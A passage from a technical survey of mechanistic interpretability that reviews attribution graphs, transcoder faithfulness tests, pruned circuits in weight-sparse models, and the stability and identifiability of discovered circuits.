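The strongest case study is Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to "calc: 36+59=". According to the graph, the model handles the last digits and the rough size of the numbers separately. On one path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which promotes sums ending in 5. On the other paths, features for numbers near 30 and near 59 activate features for sums near 92. The paths meet at features for sums ending in 95.

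Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each group of features in turn. Suppressing the features for either last digit weakened the whole last-digit path but left the features for sums near 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the features for sums near 92 but left the last-digit path mostly intact. General damage to the model would have weakened both paths, so this pattern is good evidence that they are separate. The effects also reached features several steps from the ones the researchers changed.

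With the 6 suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, which has the correct first digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. With the 9 suppressed, it answered 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92, so the researchers warn against reading too much into these wrong answers. Suppressing the feature for the 6-and-9 pair spread the answers over a range of about 5, and suppressing the features for sums ending in 95 spread them more widely.

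This graph covers one sum. To see whether the same connections appear across all 10,000 sums, the researchers looked at virtual weights, the part of each edge that doesn't depend on the prompt. Among features active on at least ten sums, most connections made sense. Features for single numbers fed features for pairs of endings, which fed features for sums.

Outside such a narrow task, virtual weights are much less reliable. All features share one residual stream, so almost every pair has some connection. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights joined features that were never active together. A large weight between two features is therefore not evidence that one influences the other.

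Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition differently. They found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, much as the one-layer transformer does when it adds numbers and takes the remainder. In a joint review, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues note that attribution graphs don't seem to recover this structure and instead show separate features for different pairs of inputs. They argue that transcoders can split a smooth structure into separate features because they are trained to preserve information, not geometry. Ameisen and colleagues consider the two accounts broadly compatible. Suppressing features can show that last digits and rough sizes follow separate paths, but not whether the model itself divides the numbers into the pieces that the CLT found.

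### Tests over many features

In addition to case studies, where researchers choose which features to test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. A feature's influence on the output, calculated from $B$, predicted the effect of ablating it better than its direct edge to the output did, and much better than its strength alone. The graph's multi-step paths therefore contain information about the original model.

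They then compared how much one feature influences another in the graph with how much ablating the first changes the second in the model. The rank correlation was 0.72. Few pairs had a large influence in the graph and no effect in the model, or the reverse. But the comparison included pairs joined by direct edges, for which agreement is partly built in, so the correlation for indirect effects alone may be lower. A rank correlation also measures only whether larger influences go with larger effects. And because influence has no sign, the researchers used only the size of each effect, so a graph in which half the features had effects in the wrong direction could score equally well.

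The last test covers the local replacement model as a whole. The researchers made the same small change in this model and in the original, for example by altering an early feature, and compared how the residual stream changed at each later layer. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two changes of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 have an error of exactly 0.4, so the local model gets the size of the change about right and its direction somewhat wrong. Agreement declines with every further layer. The direction gets gradually worse, while the size can become extremely inaccurate, possibly because the local model keeps the rescaling factors fixed. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and considerably worse on size, even though they reconstructed activations better. PLTs gave broadly similar results.

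The case studies can succeed despite this decline because their tests are coarse. They change whole groups of features at the most effective layer and check whether the activity of other groups rises or falls, whereas the graph predicts how much each feature should change at each layer. The tests therefore support a circuit's rough outline, and predictions over a few layers, much better than precise predictions over many layers.

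Testing features one at a time also has limits. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) ranked CLT features by the effect of ablating each one separately and found that most had no effect. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma 2 2B and 255 in Llama 3.2 1B had any effect. The paper attributes this to redundancy among the features, so it makes sense to suppress related features in groups, even though this gives the analyst more choices to make.

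### Circuits of SAE features

Researchers built circuits from SAE features before CLTs existed. In 2024, Marks and colleagues used such circuits to study how models match verbs to their subjects and how gender bias affects their answers. The paper on *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for attribution graphs, explains how SAE-based and CLT-based circuits differ (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025).

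In a circuit of SAE features, each feature's weight is the change in the model's performance if that feature were set to zero, and each edge is the direct effect of one feature on another. Marks and colleagues estimate these effects from gradients, as attribution patching does, and the estimates can be wrong because the MLPs between the features are nonlinear. For example, suppose a later feature's strength is the amount by which its input exceeds 3, or zero if the input is below 3. Its input is 4, of which an earlier feature supplies 2. The gradient estimate is that removing the earlier feature lowers the later feature's strength by 2, but it actually falls by only 1, from 1 to 0.

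Attribution graphs don't need such estimates for their edges, because transcoders replace the MLPs and everything else is fixed. The edges are therefore exact, but they describe a substitute that may work differently from the original model. Checking for such differences requires the tests of knock-on effects described above. Edges between SAE features describe the original model only approximately, and an investigator can check whether an estimate is poor by ablating the feature and measuring the effect.

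Earlier tools for SAE circuits needed a set of prompts and a way to score the answers, whereas an attribution graph needs only one prompt. This makes attribution graphs easier to produce, but each one describes only a single computation. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

### Replications

Ameisen and colleagues worked on Anthropic's own models, which outsiders can't inspect. Hanna and colleagues therefore repeted two of Anthropic's experiments on Gemma 2 2B, a model with public weights. The first used the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The attribution graph for this prompt contained a group of Texas features between "Dallas" and the answer "Austin", and the graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" contained a group of California features. On the Dallas prompt, the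 researchers multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original strength, in layers 16 to 21.

| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | below 3.6% | 30.3% |

General damage would lower the probability of "Austin" but would be very unlikely to make "Sacramento" the top answer, so the result is good evidence that these features stand for the state and that the model uses them to choose the capital. It doesn't show that they act through the "say a capital" features that come next in the graph, because the California features might promote "Sacramento" directly. The strengths used are also far outside the normal range.

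The second experiment also uses a prompt about Michael Jordan, this time in Spanish. The model normally continues "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" with "baloncesto en la NBA". When the researchers multiplied the strength of the Spanish features by −2, it wrote "basket for the Boston Celtics", a team Jordan never played for. The output switched to English but was still about basketball, which fits a graph with separate paths for language and sport.

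*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These results show that groups outside Anthropic can train CLTs that leave little to error nodes. The scores are higher than the 0.61 and 0.80 from Anthropic's example, but the models and prompts differ, so the gap doesn't show that the newer CLTs are better. Neither score measures whether the graphs describe the models correctly.

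Lindsey and colleagues report that CLTs also beat PLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, even with the same number of parameters, though the gap was not dramatic. Two of the variations they describe show that whether a change appears to help can depend on the measure. Adding a linear connection from the input of each PLT to its output lowered the reconstruction error on GPT-2 but generally did not improve the replacement score. The connection may just pass on errors from earlier layers. The researchers also trained one set of transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened from 0.723 to 0.705.

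### A matched comparison on an image model

Most tests of attribution graphs check that suppressing the features in a graph has the predicted effect. They rarely check whether features chosen in a simpler way would have done just as well. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) made this comparison in *DifFRACT* on FLUX.1, which generates images from text by turning random noise into an image over several steps. FLUX.1 has separate streams of activations for the text and the image. The researchers trained a transcoder for each stream at 16 layers and built graphs that each explain the activity of a single feature, such as one for red areas of the image. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also built graphs for models that take images as input.

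FLUX.1 tends to draw things in their usual colours even when the prompt asks for another. For example, it often draws a red stop sign when asked for a white one. In the graph, features on the words "stop sign" raise the red feature's activation more than the word "white" lowers it. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the red feature together with three others, and varied only how they chose those three. They used 8 prompts, with 30 random starting points for each, and a person judged the images without knowing which selection method had been used.

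| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Plus three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Plus three most specific to the prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Plus three most often active with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Plus three from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

Choosing features from the graph raised the rate of producing the requested colour from 36.2% to 82.1%. This is not strong support for the graph by itself, because choosing features that are often active together with the red one did nearly as well, and the difference of 5.4 points is not statistically significant. The graph's clearer advantage is that its features destroyed the object less often. Of the roughly 33 images in which they did destroy it, 30 came from one prompt, for a blue strawberry. On two other image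 models, the graph had a larger lead in producing the requested colour (81.9% against 62.7%, and 65.7% against 41.4%), counting only cases where the model had shown the usual colour. A vision-language model judged those images.

Mazur and colleagues also tested a negative edge, since the completeness and replacement scores don't show whether an edge is positive or negative. In the graph for a cat feature, they found a feature that is active on the word "dog" and appears to suppress cat features. On prompts for a dog, reversing this feature alone never produced a cat, and suppressing the dog features alone produced one in 1 of 36 images. Doing both produced a cat in 13 of 36, even though the researchers suppressed the dog features less strongly. This is evidence that the feature suppresses cats, as the graph indicates. But because the suppression strength changed, the comparison doesn't isolate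 the feature's contribution. That would require also testing the dog features alone at the weaker setting.

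## Detecting a circuit that gives the right output by the wrong mechanism

Two sorting programs can return the same list while moving the items in different orders, and a transcoder can likewise reproduce an MLP's outputs using different steps. Researchers call this mechanistic unfaithfulness. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) traces the risk to the switch from SAEs, which describe activations, to transcoders, which imitate computations. A transcoder that works differently from the MLP may give different outputs from it on inputs unlike the transcoder's training data, and the coarse tests in the usual case studies of attribution graphs could miss this.

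### A two-step computation rewritten as one step

The clearest demonstration uses a network small enough to write out in full. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, set its weights by hand, so they knew the correct circuit. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are two MLP layers and no attention. The four neurons of the first layer compute

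$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0. So e + f is 1 when a XOR b is true and 0 otherwise, and g + h does the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron, which is 1 only when both XORs are true:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

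Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on all 16 possible inputs. Both reconstructed every output perfectly. The PLT for the second layer read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does. The CLT never activated a second-layer feature. Four of its first-layer features each responded to one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer directly. A simplified version of one of them is

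$$t = \text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$$

This is 1 on the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 on the other 15. It adds 1 to e and g in the first layer and 1 to i in the second.

Ablating e reveals the difference, which comparing outputs can't do. With e ablated on the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the real second layer receives only g, and the answer changes from true to false. The CLT's answer stays true because no active feature in its circuit reads e.

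| Input (a, b, c, d) | e + f | g + h | i in the network | i in the CLT's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1), with e set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One reader of the work suggested also trying inputs other than 1 and −1. For example, with the simplified features, if a is 1.5, b is −1.5, and c and d are both 1, then e is 2 and the network gives i = 1. But the feature t gives ReLU(3 + 0 − 3) = 0, and so do its three counterparts for the other true combinations. These inputs have no meaning as logic, but the mismatch shows that the network and the features compute i differently.

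### Why the training penalty favours the shortcut

A CLT's sparsity penalty depends on a feature's strength and on the combined length of all its decoder vectors. Suppose that every strength is 1. On (1, −1, 1, −1), a CLT that followed the network's steps would need one feature for e, one for g and one for i. If each had a decoder of length 1, the lengths would add up to 3. The shortcut feature writes the same three values, and the length of its combined decoder is only

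$$\sqrt{1^2+1^2+1^2} = 1.73$$

The tanh function in the penalty can widen the gap, and once the function levels off, the comparison is closer to 1 versus 3. A TopK CLT limits only the number of active features, so it doesn't penalize extra decoder vectors. The training loss doesn't reward a CLT for keeping the intermediate step.

Lange and colleagues propose measuring the length of each layer's decoder vector separately and adding the lengths. In this example, that would raise the shortcut's penalty to √2 + 1, or about 2.41, which is still less than 3. A reader who briefly tried such a penalty on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed over the layers. This change to the penalty may therefore not be enough to fix the problem.

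However, the number of dictionary features that shortcuts need grows exponentially with the number of XORs. Two XORs give four combinations to recognise, but 20 would give 2^20, or about a million, while a network like this one would need only 41 neurons. Lange and colleagues accept that this may force a CLT to keep the intermediate steps in larger problems. But a CLT only has to cover the combinations that are common in its training data, and some passages of text recur almost word for word.

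### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

If CLTs do move computation into early features, their early layers should have unusually many active features. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and PLTs on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. They trained the PLTs on all layers jointly to make the comparison fair. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the PLTs had similar numbers in every layer. So the imbalance can't come only from the first layer having more to represent.

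They also built attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B with an existing CLT and existing PLTs, and measured how much each layer's features contributed directly to the most likely next token. Every layer contributed a similar amount with the PLTs, but nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers with the CLT. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an early CLT feature's measured contribution includes everything it writes to later layers. The pattern would be much the same if the CLT had correctly merged features that persist through the network.

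The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how Gemma completes the MIT licence, a standard software licence that appears in many code files. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the PLT graph, one group of late features promotes forms of "sell", and another responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. Together they suggest that the model applies general grammar and adds a correction for this particular text. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb-list features. Its "sell" features connect mainly to features for individual words in the first two layers, which suggests that the model has memorised the sequence.

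Lange and colleagues found the verb-list features active on 11 of 20 new passages containing verb lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering the features in the negative direction changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect in a made-up licence. So the features aren't specific to the MIT licence, and the model can respond to them. But steering doesn't show that the model relies on them when it completes the real licence, where memorisation might be enough. The researchers call their evidence from language models indirect for this reason. Nobody knows the true circuit, and the intermediate structure could be an artefact of the PLTs.

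Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for unfaithfulness without choosing a prompt. For every feature in two open CLTs, they calculated how much of its decoder goes to later layers and how closely its encoder matches a neuron in the layer it reads from. The two measures were negatively correlated in every layer, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. Features that match no neuron typically send more than 80% of their squared decoder length to later layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections don't follow the model's computation. However, a feature that correctly merged the work of several layers might also match no single neuron.

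A model with more realistic computations and known intermediate steps would allow a better test. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a transformer in which each MLP output is, by construction, the sum of a few known vectors. In that model, the average cosine similarity to the true vectors was 52.6% higher for transcoder features than for SAE features. The experiment used single-MLP transcoders, so it can't show whether a CLT would skip a layer.

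### Is a skipped step always a mistake?

One reader objected that the MIT licence case shows only that this CLT missed a feature, as every dictionary does. Lange replied that missing middle-layer features is the failure in question, and that the training loss makes it systematic. The GPT-2 comparison gives some support to the claim that the failure is systematic, but the licence case can't, because it is a single example. To establish the claim, researchers would need to count how often CLTs miss intermediate features that ablation has shown to matter, compared with PLTs of the same size.

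Another reader cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. Lange considers faithfulness a stronger requirement than correct prediction, because two programs can multiply any pair of numbers correctly by different methods. The appropriate standard depends on how people will use the circuit. They can ignore differences that never affect the model's answers if they only want to forecast those answers, but not if they want to edit the model, as the ablation of e shows.

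Merging layers can also be a reasonable simplification. When several layers contribute to the same feature without using one another's outputs, they act like one large MLP, and a single CLT feature describes them well. Chains of amplification are harder to judge. Ameisen and colleagues point out that merging such a chain helps an analyst follow it when a PLT misses one of its links. But in their PLT graph for the Copenhagen prompt, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other. The CLT graph shows none of this. If the model itself works this way, the CLT has left out an interaction between two concepts as well as the repetition of one.

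Lange and colleagues suggest checking which direction each layer writes in. A later layer that writes in nearly the same direction as an earlier one may only be amplifying the earlier layer's output. If the two outputs are nearly perpendicular and the later layer depends on the earlier one, the model is carrying out a separate step, as with e and i in the Boolean network.

### How repeated data misleads a per-layer transcoder

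A PLT can't skip a layer, since it has to match each MLP's output from that MLP's input. Olah shows that it can still learn the wrong mechanism within one. His example is a layer that takes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Trained on random inputs, a transcoder learned almost exactly these pieces. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of a single point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The layer treats p like any other input, but the transcoder now learned an extra feature for it:

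$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

With λ = 1 and b = 2, this feature has a strength of 1 on p and reproduces the correct output by itself. The sparsity penalty favours it because the true mechanism needs three active features on p. In Olah's experiments, how strongly such features formed depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty.

A small change to the input exposes the memorised feature. If the first input falls from 1 to 0.9, the real layer outputs (0.9, 1, 1) in its first three dimensions. The memorised feature's strength also falls to 0.9, so it outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The Jacobian collects all such responses in a matrix, whose entries are the rates at which each output changes with each input. For the first three dimensions at p, the two Jacobians are

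$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad J_{\text{feature}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The transcoder gets p right, but its mechanism is wrong because it makes each output depend on all three inputs. When flattened into vectors, the two matrices have a cosine similarity of 0.58.

Olah's proposed remedy is to penalise this difference during training. Calculating a full Jacobian for a large layer is expensive, but one can estimate the squared difference from the responses to random directions $v$:

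$$\mathbb{E}_v\left[\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v \rVert_2^2\right]$$

In the toy model, the extra penalty removed the memorised feature, but the features for the three inputs involved remained slightly off. Olah warns that a transcoder could lower the penalty without learning the right mechanism, by learning features that are barely active but have large weights. These change the Jacobian while adding little to the loss. He also doesn't expect a good transcoder to match the Jacobian exactly. If the model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian will include small effects from those other features, which an explanation should leave out.

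### Jacobians of real transcoders

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, measured the same similarity on Anthropic's 18-layer model and found that larger transcoders were less faithful. They propose replacing transcoder features with small linear maps. A transcoder feature always writes the same vector, at varying strength. Each of the new units instead applies a matrix to its input when some condition is met, so one unit can transform many different inputs. At the same number of active units, the new method matched the model's Jacobian substantially better, and its faithfulness held up better as it grew. The researchers describe the method as unfinished, and some of the maps had no clear meaning.

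In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similarity of only about 0.3 between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely match one of the model's own neurons. Those features alone reached about 0.3, while all the others together reached only about 0.05.

The figure of 0.3 is hard to judge by itself because some mismatch is inevitable. With 50 active features, a transcoder's output can respond in at most 50 independent directions, while this MLP's can respond in up to 2,560. The gap between the two groups of features is more informative. It suggests that most features without a matching neuron help reconstruct the layer's output but don't reflect how the layer computes it. It also means a PLT graph isn't a reliable standard for judging a CLT graph.

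Ablation results for such features can be confusing. In Llama 3.1 8B, Shabalin and Piotrowski studied 87 transcoder features that write to the part of a layer's output used for addition. Subtracting the contributions of the 63 that match neurons lowered the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%. Subtracting those of the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and they regard these 24 as artefacts of training. Yet subtracting all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%, so the 24 do have an effect once the others are removed. This may be because their decoders partly overlap with the neurons' output directions, so subtracting them removes more of what the neurons wrote.

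### Circuits pruned from weight-sparse models

Researchers can avoid replacement models by training a language model that is easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with every neuron and channel outside it frozen at its average value.

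These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar training loss. The circuit that selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another records its type, and an attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type. Ablating a task's circuit in the intact model badly damaged performance on that task.

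The best evidence that the models work this way comes from a circuit that closes nested lists. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, so the same number of open brackets gives a weaker signal in a longer list. Two open brackets in a nested list average 0.2 over 10 tokens but 0.05 over 40, which is less than the 0.1 from a flat list with one open bracket in 10 tokens. The model should therefore treat long nested lists as flat. Gao and colleagues found that the unpruned model did fail on them, and that unmatched brackets in a code comment made it close a flat list as if it were nested. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists.

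In 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program reproduced the main results on models trained on simple stories and compared the pruned circuits with the original models. The circuits were readable but often unfaithful. In one task, the model completes sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". The pruning data contained only pairs of names with opposite genders, so a circuit could get the right answer by using either the first name's gender or the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the original model was still right 81% of the time, so it must mostly have used the first name. Yet many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss produced circuits that were almost always wrong on such sentences.

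Pruning also found a circuit for a nonsensical task, predicting "is" after a sentence about a male name and "when" after one about a female name. This circuit had about 30 nodes and was over 95% accurate, while the circuit for choosing the right pronoun had about 10 nodes. In another circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over all tokens, although it attends to the name in the original model. The circuit still worked because it had kept only nodes that are strongly active on names.

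Such results are possible because freezing almost every node changes the model drastically. The search can select removals whose effects cancel. It can also exploit the model's final rescaling step, which enlarges whatever is left. When the researcher held the rescaling factors at their original values, circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. These circuits did better on same-gender sentences in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one.

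These experiments don't show that Gao and colleagues' circuits are wrong. The researcher set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but thought that setting them to their averages might have been more faithful. The criticism also concerns only the pruning method, not weight-sparse training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights make sense individually. But Gao and colleagues consider freezing nodes at their averages an imperfect test and think that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. A commenter on the replication proposed ablating random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, instead of always ablating all of them. A circuit that depends on effects cancelling out would fail on some subsets.

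### A procedure for finding the wrong mechanism

Suppose that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" connects Dallas features directly to "Austin", with no Texas features in between. The model may have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, or it may have used Texas as an intermediate step that the CLT missed. An investigator could test which of these happened.

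1. Test unusual inputs on which the two explanations predict different answers. The prompt could place an invented town in Texas and ask for the capital of its state. If the model answers "Austin", it can work from the state, though it might still use a memorised link for Dallas. The investigator should also run the full replacement model on these prompts and compare its error rate with that on ordinary ones, because it makes many mistakes even there.
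2. Ablate the suspected intermediate step in the original model. This means removing the information about Texas at a middle layer, or replacing it with information about California, and checking whether the answer changes as expected. To find out whether a particular later MLP uses the information, the investigator can remove it from that MLP's input alone and leave it in the residual stream for everything else.
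3. Build a PLT graph for the same prompt, with a similar number of active features. A Texas feature that appears only in the PLT graph is a good candidate for ablation, but the disagreement doesn't show which graph is right. A circuit of neurons, like those of Arora and colleagues, offers another comparison and needs no replacement model.
4. Make small changes to the activations at "Dallas" and compare how the original model and the local replacement model respond, layer by layer. Small changes keep the model close to its normal state. Even on ordinary prompts the two models agree only roughly after one layer and less after several, so the investigator should make changes of the same size to other active features as a baseline. A skipped step becomes more likely if the responses differ much more for Dallas than for the other features, especially from the layer where the PLT graph places Texas.

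## Checking whether another analyst would find the same circuit

Every test so far measures how well one circuit matches the model. A second analyst who studied the same behaviour with other prompts or settings might find a different circuit that passes the same tests. The difference could come from noise in the search, or it could mean that wrong circuits can also pass the tests.

### Running the analysis on a random network

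In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a similar control for neural networks. As Heap and colleagues did with SAEs, researchers would repeat the whole analysis on copies of the model with random weights, which can't contain the claimed mechanism. If the real model scores $T$ and $B$ random copies score $T_1, \dots, T_B$, the p-value is

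$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T_b \ge T}{B + 1}$$

If 20 random copies all score lower than the real model, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If one copy matches the real model, p is 2/21, or 0.095.

The researchers tried this on linear probes. In BERT, an older language model, probes at every layer separated positive from negative film reviews far better than chance. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of the model with random weights, probably because single words often reveal a review's tone and random layers pass that information on. A milder control keeps the trained embeddings and randomises only the layers after them. With this control on Pythia 160M, probes predicting places' map coordinates explained about 45% of the variance from the embeddings alone and about 38% after the random layers. By the last layers, probes on the trained model did clearly better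 than those on the randomised models, so training had contributed more than the embeddings.

A circuit that beats such a control depends on something the model learned, but it may be one of many that do. *The Dead Salmons* separates four problems that people often lump together as fragility:

- Estimation error: the result changes with the sample of prompts or the random seed. More data reduces it.
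- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the model poorly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well, and more data of the same kind doesn't help.
- Mismatch between measure and claim: a probe shows that information is present, for example, and the researcher concludes that the model uses it.

Random networks mainly help reveal mismatches between what is measured and what is claimed. A small network shows why non-identifiability needs a different remedy. Its input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B both copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. An analyst tests each possible circuit by setting the nodes outside it to 0.

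| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits reproduce the network's normal output. Choosing the smallest one doesn't determine which is correct, because A and B are interchangeable. Only the circuit with both nodes passes the interventions in the last two columns. In a large model, though, nobody knows beforehand which interventions would distinguish the candidate circuits.

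### An exhaustive search of toy networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common this ambiguity is by using networks small enough to list every candidate. Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that made no errors.

They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate. Suppose that a neuron has these activations, which are invented:

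| Inputs | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

The neuron computes OR if every activation above 0.2 counts as true, but AND if only activations above 0.8 do. Either label is acceptable if the later neurons can be labeled consistently with it. The 85 circuits had an average of about 536 complete sets of labels each, for a total of 45,543 explanations of one very small network.

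The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that respond to interchange interventions as the algorithms' variables should. They found 159 placements of these variables with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, some for each algorithm.

No network had exactly one explanation, and larger networks had more. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the researchers searched only the sparser circuits.

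Some of this multiplicity comes from the design of the search, which counts two circuits as different even if one only adds a redundant neuron to the other. The neuron in the table has three levels, so "how many inputs are on" describes it better than either gate. XOR also has only four possible inputs, whereas a language model has to handle far more varied ones. The number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on up to four gates at once. But a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone, so more complex data doesn't reliably remove the problem.

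### Measuring how much two circuits overlap

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so researchers extract several and compare them. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either:

$$J(C_1, C_2) = \frac{\lvert C_1 \cap C_2 \rvert}{\lvert C_1 \cup C_2 \rvert}$$

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, applied seven versions of attribution patching to the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B. They compared each resulting circuit with the median of the seven. On the indirect object task, one version gave a circuit of 9 connections, while the median circuit had 6. The two share a single connection, so

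$$J = \frac{1}{9 + 6 - 1} = \frac{1}{14} \approx 0.07$$

On the greater-than task, a circuit of 10 connections shared 3 with a median circuit of 28. Together they had 35 distinct connections, so the overlap was 3/35, or 0.09. Because the circuits differ in size, the highest possible overlap was 10/28, or 0.36, which would require the larger circuit to contain all 10 connections of the smaller one.

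The greater-than result is more worrying than the indirect object result. The two greater-than circuits each disagreed with the full model on only about 20% of prompts, so two analysts could report equally good circuits that have almost nothing in common. On the indirect object task, all seven circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so none of them was a good explanation.

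Méloux and colleagues trace much of the instability to variation in the effects of single connections. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection varied between prompts by about half its average, and fast estimates from gradients often varied by more than their average. Changing the prompts in the dataset can therefore shift a connection's average effect, and even a small shift can move the connection across the cut-off for inclusion in the circuit. When they resampled the prompts with replacement, a procedure called bootstrapping, the average overlap between circuits was 0.56. It was 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts, although that test covered fewer tasks. They tentatively propose an average overlap of 0.8 under bootstrapping as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

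They also point out that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability. Better estimates might make the circuits converge, but a non-identifiable circuit would remain ambiguous even with unlimited data.

### Reducing the variance

A follow-up study shows that better estimates do help. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, changed how attribution patching scores a connection. The version with integrated gradients takes $K$ steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one and averages the gradients $g_k$, the rates at which the output responds to the connection's activation $a$. It therefore gives every gradient the same weight, while the new method weights each one by how far the activation actually moves in that step:

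$$I_{\text{old}} = \frac{a^K - a^0}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad I_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

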